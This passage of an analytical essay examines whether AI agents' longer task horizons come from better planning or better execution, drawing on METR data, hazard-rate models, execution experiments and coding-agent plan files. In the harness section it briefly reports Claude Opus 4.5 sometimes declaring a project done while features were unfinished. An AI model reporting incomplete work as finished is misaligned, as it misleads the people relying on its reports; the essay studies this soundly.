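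The longest time horizons are the least certain. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Even the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 extends from under 3 hours to over 12.

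Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented a new round of METR's evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, that its errors are independent, and that any error ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives

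n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives the 69 steps mentioned earlier for an agent that is 99% reliable, and about 693 steps for one that is 99.9% reliable. When errors are rare, n is close to 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time.

We can apply this to METR's figures by treating each minute of human work as a step. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes then implies an 18% chance of failure per minute, and Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes implies a chance of about 0.1%. Lower failure rates could account for the whole 200-fold increase in horizon without any improvement in planning. However, this doesn't show that planning stayed the same, because bad plans are one cause of failure.

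The time a task takes a human is also a poor proxy for the number of steps an agent takes. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people, partly because they can often write code in one go that a person would build up by trial and error. Writing it in one go might require more planning than the person did, or only better recall of similar programs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the difficulty of a task vary freely with its length and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

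Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive screens poorly. An agent that misreads a button will fail however good its plan is, so a time horizon doesn't measure how far ahead a model plans.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

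Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. This model roughly fits METR's data, which Ord took as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

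If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, so the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long. In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found ratios of 4 to 6 across models.

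The prediction was less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. On its original suite of 170 tasks, METR measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.7. Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks and succeeded more often on long ones than Ord's model predicts.

One explanation is that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which allows for this:

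P = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant rate in February 2026.

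Under a Weibull curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 3.1 to the power 1/k, or about 6.6 when k is 0.6. A ratio of 10.7 would need a k of about 0.48. But Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents, which puzzled Ord. METR's curve also fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve does.

Hamilton suggests that people have a lower k because they correct their errors better. He found no relationship between a model's size and its k, and newer models improved mainly through a lower failure rate throughout the task. If this reading is right, the way newer agents' success falls with task length has not become more like people's.

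METR's research note offers a statistical explanation for part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours, reducing the ratio between them from roughly ten to about four. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably widen the gap too.

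### Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty

Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make an agent's failure rate appear to fall when it is constant on every task, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose that, at every length, an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. It completes 80% of 14-minute tasks and 50% of 87-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is about six times its 80% horizon. The overall failure rate appears to fall because the hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and the successes on longer tasks come mainly from the easy ones.

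METR's data show large differences of this kind. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every task, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

If an agent fails a task every time, random slips are probably not the cause. It may lack some knowledge or skill, or it may choose an unworkable approach each time. A newer model's longer horizon could therefore come from learning how to approach more tasks, as well as from greater reliability at each step.

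*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* models success without dividing a task into steps. It treats the task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. An agent with score h succeeds at a task with score t with probability h / (h + t). This is METR's curve with β equal to 1, and it predicts a ratio of 4 between the two horizons, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Under this model, a longer task is like a stronger opponent rather than a longer series of opponents, and an agent could succeed at it by getting better at planning or at any other relevant skill.

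Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't show that failure rates fall within a task, because any such curve with β of at most 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising failure rate. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. With a constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in one attempt at a two-hour task. This holds even when some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the failure rate fell during a task, the agent would be more likely to succeed in the one attempt at the two-hour task.

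Zhao found no clear evidence in METR's data that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. For the five leading models on the original suite, the results suggested that it rises. Zhao also cites an analysis which found that requiring an agent to succeed on four attempts in a row shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3. A constant failure rate would shorten it by a factor of four.

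These results rest on strong assumptions, including that attempts at the same task are independent. On the newer suite, the evidence for rising rates disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with people. A rising rate could also mean either that errors accumulate as the agent works or that long tasks are harder in ways their length doesn't capture, for instance because more of their parts have to fit together. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on several lengths of the same task.

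### Execution when the plan is supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated execution by removing the need to plan. They gave models a dictionary that assigns common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "chair" is −42, the total is 17 after the first word and −25 after the second. The words provide the plan and the dictionary provides all the knowledge required, so the model only has to look up numbers and add them.

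The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models with 4 to 27 billion, with thinking turned off and no written reasoning steps. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until about turn 69.

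Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even where their first turns were equally accurate. Longer runs therefore don't require better planning, either in practice or in the arithmetic. However, accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so it was wrong to treat p as constant in the arithmetic.

Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in a model's history so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. This measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total is wrong, so the decline isn't just earlier errors carrying over. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they also became less accurate when it contained errors.

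With thinking on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in its context. Alternatively, the model may ignore its earlier answers when it reasons about a new turn. This second explanation has some support, because the reasoning never referred back to those answers and models without thinking also improved when they could see only the most recent turns.

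The same Qwen3 models still showed this effect with thinking off, so their training alone didn't remove it. Prompting models to write out their steps didn't remove it either. The improvement may need both the training and writing out the steps, but Sinha and colleagues did not test a model before and after reinforcement learning.

They also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy:

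| Model | Steps completed in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, immediate answer | Fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error every 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one every 540. All the models had the same perfect plan, so these are differences in execution. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 is less informative about training, because V3 had to answer immediately while R1 could write out its work first. Other models without reasoning training completed many more steps when they wrote out their work.

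Adding numbers is simpler than the work software agents do, and each step has only one right answer. The experiment shows that better execution can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete, but it doesn't show how much of the growth in METR's time horizons came from better execution.

### Looking for bad plans in failed runs

Transcripts of failed runs could show whether agents more often choose the wrong steps or carry out the right ones badly. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model. The newer model was much better at using tools, better at reasoning and writing code, and more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. These are mostly improvements in execution and recovery.

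Agents still struggled when they received no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information without being told to. Failing to look for information is closer to poor planning than to unreliable execution, because the agent has to anticipate what a later step will require.

Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs, annotated by other researchers, from three benchmarks in which agents browse, shop or act in a simulated household. They estimate that in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, the agent repeated earlier mistakes until the run collapsed.

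But one of the labels they counted covers plans that are too long or illogical because of earlier errors. In those runs, a bad step led to a bad plan, so attributing the failure to either planning or execution would be partly arbitrary. The estimates also depend on the researchers' judgment of which errors were repetitions.

Transcripts provide much better evidence about written plans than about latent ones. Suppose that the agent working on the online shop edits `prices.py` and `checkout.py` but leaves the test unchanged. If it had listed all three files, it executed a good plan badly. If it had listed only the two it edited, the plan was bad. If it wrote no list, the transcript can't show whether the plan or the execution failed, because the agent may have represented the third edit in its activations and then lost it, or never anticipated it.

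Other evidence comes from tasks where the main difficulty is deciding what to do. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This suggests that models have improved less at choosing a worthwhile course of action than at carrying one out. However, such tasks also require taste and knowledge of the field, and reinforcement learning is harder to apply to them because no program can check the result.

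Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter 80% time horizons on real work than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. He attributes the difference to how messy that work is. Messy tasks probably require more planning, but they also give agents more chances to make ordinary mistakes.

### Swapping the planner or the executor

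A more direct approach is to have one model write the plan and another carry it out. Suppose an older model completes 30% of a set of tasks by itself and a newer one completes 60%. If the older model completes 55% when it follows the newer one's plans, most of the improvement came from planning. If it completes only 35%, most came from execution. Having the newer model follow the older one's plans would check the result.

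Sinha and colleagues did half of such a swap by giving every model the same perfect plan and changing only the executor. Two experiments on mathematics and logic questions, described earlier, come closer to swapping the planner. In Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids, a trained model chose when its base model should begin each reasoning behaviour. Zhang and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned model reasoning that other models had written. In both cases, a weaker model did much better once another model had chosen its steps, so training seems to have improved those choices. But both experiments used single questions without tools, and the choices were mostly about what to write next.

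Swaps also tend to overstate the importance of planning. A plan such as "make the function return the amount and then the currency" already contains part of the solution, so a stronger planner can do some of the executor's work. Researchers would have to limit how much detail each plan includes. Even then, the swap would measure only the planning that a model can put into words, because a latent plan stays in the activations of the model that formed it.

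### How to count recovery from errors

METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Much of an agent's success on such tasks depends on how it responds when something goes wrong. An initial plan can't cover unforeseeable problems, and an agent that only followed its plan would continue to the next step despite them.

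Agents that recover from their errors can complete much longer tasks. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of them. Only 0.1% of its steps then ruin the task, so its 50% length is about 693 steps instead of 69. An agent that makes errors in only 0.1% of its steps but never repairs them has the same 50% length. Because the two agents have the same success rates, studies should report the error rate and the share of errors repaired separately.

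Some repairs, such as opening the file named in a failed test's output, require no planning, so this kind of recovery counts as reliable execution. It may be a large part of what agents learn in long training runs, since most successes of Dang and colleagues' command-line agents were recoveries.

Other repairs require a new plan. Suppose the agent finds that the shop's database never stored the currency. It has to add a column, fill in the missing values and only then change the three files. If the agent works out this order before a failed test reveals it, it has planned midway through the task. Researchers should count this as planning from the moment the agent revises its remaining steps, and examine separately whether the new plan is in its activations or its text.

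Agents recover less easily when they get no signal that they have made a mistake. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their running total at every turn. The Gemma-3 models improved at first, but they used up their context sooner, and then their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 models with thinking on barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking for earlier ones.

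## To-do lists, plan files and notes in coding agents

A coding agent that works for hours produces more text than fits in its model's context window, so it often has to keep its plan in a file or list outside that window. Researchers can delete or rewrite such a plan without changing the model, which makes it much easier to experiment on than a plan in the model's activations.

### One session, from plan to resumption

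Suppose the online shop has to store a currency with every price. The agent reads the code and writes five items in `plan.md`: add a currency column to the database, fill it in for old orders, then change `prices.py`, `checkout.py` and the test. While working on the second item, it finds old orders that don't record the customer's country. It decides to treat these as orders in pounds and notes the decision in `plan.md`.

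During the third item, the context window fills up. The harness has the model summarise the session and replaces the older text with the summary, a step called compaction. The agent then rereads `plan.md`, checks the log of saved changes and goes back to `prices.py`.

| Stage | In the context window | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan written | The request, the code it has read, its reasoning and the plan | `plan.md` with five open items |
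| Two items done | All of that, plus commands, errors and edits | The changed database, and `plan.md` with two items ticked and one decision |
| Window full | Everything so far, plus a new summary | The same, plus a half-finished `prices.py` |
| After compaction | The request and the summary | The same |
| Work resumed | The summary, `plan.md` and the code it has reread | `plan.md` with a third item ticked once `prices.py` works |

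Compaction leaves the weights unchanged but removes the activations for the deleted text, including anything they represented about `checkout.py`. The model can work some of this out again from the code, but if the decision about pounds appeared only in the deleted reasoning, the agent might make a different one.

Even an agent with an excellent latent plan would need notes to continue after compaction or in a new session. Failing without them is therefore evidence about the agent's memory, but only weak evidence about how far ahead it plans.

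### The tools in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. *Claude Code Tools*, a list captured in December 2025, includes a to-do tool called TodoWrite and two tools for entering and leaving plan mode, where Claude works out a plan before changing any code. Anthropic later replaced TodoWrite with four tools that create, update, fetch and list tasks. According to Anthropic, Claude adds each to-do as pending, then marks it in progress when work on it starts and completed when the work is finished. Where the tools are available, Claude writes a list for most jobs that need three or more distinct actions.

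OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can use longer plan documents. In OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*, the user adds a file, `PLANS.md`, that describes how to write a plan, and states in `AGENTS.md` when Codex should use it. OpenAI reports that a very similar file let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. One version, *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)*, requires a plan for any change to several files and any task likely to take more than about an hour.

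*Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day* is a user's transcription of a template from an OpenAI talk. The agent must keep the template's sections on progress, discoveries, decisions and outcomes up to date. The plan has to be complete enough for a "single, stateless agent" to read it and produce a working result. If the plan meets that standard, another agent can take over without access to the first agent's activations.

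Codex also uses compaction. According to The Decoder, when the context fills up, the system summarises the relevant parts of the session and discards unimportant details.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* explained why compaction was not enough. When asked to build a copy of the claude.ai website, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context with a feature half finished. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the model would sometimes start a new session, find that some features worked, and declare the job done.

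Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different prompt from the rest. In the first session, called the initializer, the agent writes a setup script, a progress log (`claude-progress.txt`) and a list of features. For the claude.ai copy, the list had over 200 features, each with test steps and initially marked as failing. In every later session, the agent makes some progress on the list and leaves the code working, with notes for the next session.

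### What Anthropic removed in 2026

As its models improved, Anthropic began to remove some of these supports. In a 2026 post about a harness that builds whole applications, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness had to clear the context completely and start a new agent with a handover file. The problem mostly disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with compaction.

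With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also dropped the rule that the agent should build one feature at a time. It kept a separate planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Without the planner, the model started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The newer model could evidently divide up the work itself but still benefited from a written specification of what to build. However, the post is an engineer's account of a small number of builds and gives no success rates for these changes.

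In July 2026, Anthropic said in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request) for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. It found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The cuts covered much more than planning, so the result doesn't show the effect of removing any one planning instruction.

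A month later, Anthropic turned the to-do tools off by default for its newer models. They are now on by default only for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic's documentation states that newer models "track multi-step work without a written todo list", but includes no test results to support this.

*Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (Ishikawa, 2026), a blog post from a company that resells Anthropic's products, compares one task before and after the change. The number of turns fell from seven to five, the output from 2,286 tokens to 1,373 and the cost from $0.405 to $0.323. Ishikawa attributes the savings to the removal of ten tool calls that had only created and updated to-dos, but doesn't report whether the quality of the work changed. Without the tools, Claude explains its plan in prose before proceeding, so at least part of the written plan has moved from a list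 into ordinary text.

Anthropic has also added new places for plans. Claude Code now saves memories automatically, and in May Anthropic introduced workflows, which are scripts that Claude writes to coordinate many other agents. These scripts are external plans that a computer can execute directly.

### What the harness asks for and what training taught

An agent may write a to-do list because it learned to plan during training or because its harness includes an instruction to write one. In the examples above, much of the planning came from the harness. Anthropic's initializer writes the feature list because it is prompted to, and Codex writes a long plan when `AGENTS.md` includes an instruction to do so.

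The clearest statement about training is in OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), which describes the model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. Such training can reward useful summaries directly, but OpenAI doesn't describe how it assigned the reward, so we can't tell whether the model learned to write better summaries, to use them better, or both.

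Other developers' models have probably had practice with planning tools too. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies now train their models on the tools in their own harnesses, and both Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code have an equivalent of TodoWrite. Anthropic also says that Sonnet 4.5 can save the state of a complex task and continue in a fresh context, but does not say how the model acquired this skill.

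Some indirect evidence suggests that models write plans unprompted. Claude Code's old system prompt told Claude not to create planning, decision or analysis documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic presumably added this instruction because Claude was creating them unasked. If so, the harness was suppressing written plans as well as requesting them.

To separate the effect of training from that of the harness, researchers could run checkpoints from before and after agentic training in a harness with no planning tools or mention of plans. If the later checkpoint wrote more notes and reread them at useful moments, training must have taught it to do so.

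### Taking the plan away

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled test of plans for coding agents. They used SWE-agent, a harness whose system prompt contains a standard plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and test the patch. They gave four models 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In some runs they removed the whole plan, and in others they removed, added or reordered a step, or repeated the plan every five actions.

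To measure how closely an agent followed its plan, they computed

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out. POC is the share that it first reached in the right order. PPF is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were planned or carried out, so it falls when the agent adds an unplanned phase. If an agent skips the reproducing test but does everything else in order, PPC and POC are both 0.75, PPF is 1 and PC is about 0.83. If it also runs the project's existing tests, PPF falls to 0.8 and PC to about 0.77, even though running them is sensible, so a lower score doesn't always mean worse work.

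The four models reacted differently when the plan was gone:

| Model | Kind of model | Behaviour without the plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Distilled, specialised in coding | Mostly the same four phases | Minor drop |
| GPT-5 mini | Reasoning-trained | Often the same phases without the reproducing test | Minor drop |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General-purpose | Mostly finding code and patching it | Substantial drop |
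| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning-trained | Mostly finding code and patching it | Largest drop |

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini hardly needed the plan, because they had apparently already learned much the same workflow in training. Since that workflow is the same for every bug, this fits the view that agents learn reliable routines.

DeepSeek-R1's training put much more weight on reasoning than DeepSeek-V3's did, yet R1's performance fell more when the plan was removed. Training a model to reason about single questions apparently doesn't guarantee that it can organise a repair by itself. However, R1 also wrote tool calls in the wrong format, in 349 runs when the researchers removed only the reproducing test from the plan and in 413 when they added only a closing summary. Unstable output formatting may also have contributed to its other losses.

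Chance may explain part of the small drops. The researchers ran the standard plan three times, and depending on the model, 19% to 42% of tasks were solved in some runs but not in others. The total of 21,120 runs implies that they ran each of the other settings only once. They report the same broad pattern on the tasks with consistent results.

Without the plan, each model solved 11 to 34 tasks that it had failed with the plan, although only 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers allowed for chance. In the cases they inspected, the model had followed the plan by writing a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong and led it to write several patches that failed. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. It may also have remembered the fix from training, since many models have probably seen these public bug reports.

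An incomplete plan was worse than no plan. When the plan left out writing a test that reproduces the issue, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote such tests less consistently than they did with no plan, and solved notably fewer tasks. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation. So a written plan can override a habit learned in training, even a useful one.

The agents did not always follow the plan, however. When the plan put the patch before the reproducing test, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. DeepSeek-V3 went straight to the patch more often and solved 196 tasks instead of 191, but that gain disappeared on the tasks with consistent results.

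Repeating the standard plan every five actions raised the success rates of all four models, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably more closely. The reminders may have helped mainly by bringing the agent back to the task after it strayed.

The researchers repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks that models are less likely to have seen in training. Plan compliance was 13% lower on average. But this comparison used only the 31 tasks that at least one model could solve with the standard plan.

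The researchers or the harness supplied all these plans, so the experiment shows whether agents follow a supplied workflow, but not whether they follow their own plans. An agent without the four-phase workflow could still write down which three files to change. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with false histories has a similar limit, because they corrupted a model's earlier answers and not its plan for the remaining steps.

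A more direct test would be to alter the agent's `plan.md` partway through a repair. Researchers could delete the item for `checkout.py` and see whether the agent still changed that file. If it did, they would have to check whether it was relying on earlier reasoning in the context or had found the file again by running the tests.

### Do repository instruction files help?

`AGENTS.md` is a file of standing advice for agents, usually with an overview of the repository and instructions for building and testing the code. It can include a general procedure but rarely a plan for fixing a particular bug. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether such files help agents complete tasks, using Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code.

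One set of tasks was the 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no instruction files by developers. The other was 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories that do have them. Each agent attempted each task once in each setting. These are the average changes compared with having no file:

| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
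| A language model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| A language model | New tasks | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| The developers | New tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success rate relative to having no file is statistically significant, though agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with those written by language models (p = 0.038). With one attempt at each of 138 tasks per agent, the experiment could have missed a real benefit of a few percentage points.

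The agents did use the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it was not mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But overviews of the repository did not help them reach the files that needed changing in fewer steps, apparently because they could find those files by searching. This is not evidence of latent planning, because the agents gathered the information through tool calls.

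*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found much lower compliance in everyday use. It checked 2,053 instructions from such files against code that agents had submitted to public repositories, and average compliance was 59.8%. For most instructions, agents complied either always or never. The two results are compatible, because Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether mentioning a tool made agents use it more, and an instruction can change behaviour even if agents don't always follow it. The second study also had no comparison without the files, so agents may have followed some instructions only because they would have done the same anyway.

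### Why newer models might need fewer lists

The November 2025 harness is evidence that planning stayed largely outside the activations. Opus 4.5 started building more than it could finish before its context ran out, and a model that planned further ahead should have divided up the work. Missing memory doesn't explain this mistake, because it happened within a single context. Opus 4.5 also needed a feature list, but partly because each session started without memory, which deeper planning couldn't fix.

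On the other hand, Opus 4.6 could work without one-feature-at-a-time instructions, and even newer models no longer get a to-do list by default. We would expect both changes if more of the plan were now in the activations. But these models can still write a plan in their reasoning or replies, as Claude did in Ishikawa's test, and reread it while it stays in the context.

Better use of long contexts could also explain why the lists matter less. Anthropic says earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions, or were more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start. Each time an agent updates its to-do list, it repeats its plan at the end of the context, much like Liu and colleagues' reminders. A model that reads distant text reliably wouldn't need the repetition. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 was substantially better than Opus 4.5 at retrieving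 information from long contexts. This explanation has more direct support than deeper latent planning, though both could be true.

A model may also not need a to-do list because it has learned a routine, such as always reproducing the bug, patching it and validating the fix. Devstral-small is the clearest example.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart with a task where an early choice depends on a later step. Suppose the shop's payment form accepts only currency codes written backwards, such as "RUE" for euros, so `prices.py` has to return codes in that form. The agent reads the payment form, then some unrelated files, and then makes its first edit in `prices.py`. In the main condition, the harness restricts the agent to actions, with no reasoning, notes or code comments. The researchers score only the first edit, because the agent could use the code it has written to guide later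 steps.

They would run checkpoints of one model from before and after agentic training. The later checkpoint will probably do better in some conditions, and the explanations differ about which:

| Explanation | When the later checkpoint should do better |
|---|---|
| Deeper latent planning | Even with actions only, a short context and an unusual requirement |
| Better use of long context | Mainly when the payment form is far back, and hardly at all if the harness repeats it just before the edit |
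| Learned routine | With ordinary currency codes, but not with backwards ones |
| Planning in reasoning or prose | Only when the agent may write before it edits |

The payment form should show how it checks a code, so that the agent has to work out in advance which values will pass. If the form stated that `prices.py` must return backwards codes, the agent would only have to follow an instruction. The researchers would also need many such tasks with different requirements, because a checkpoint that had learned to copy unusual formats from nearby files could pass this task without looking ahead.
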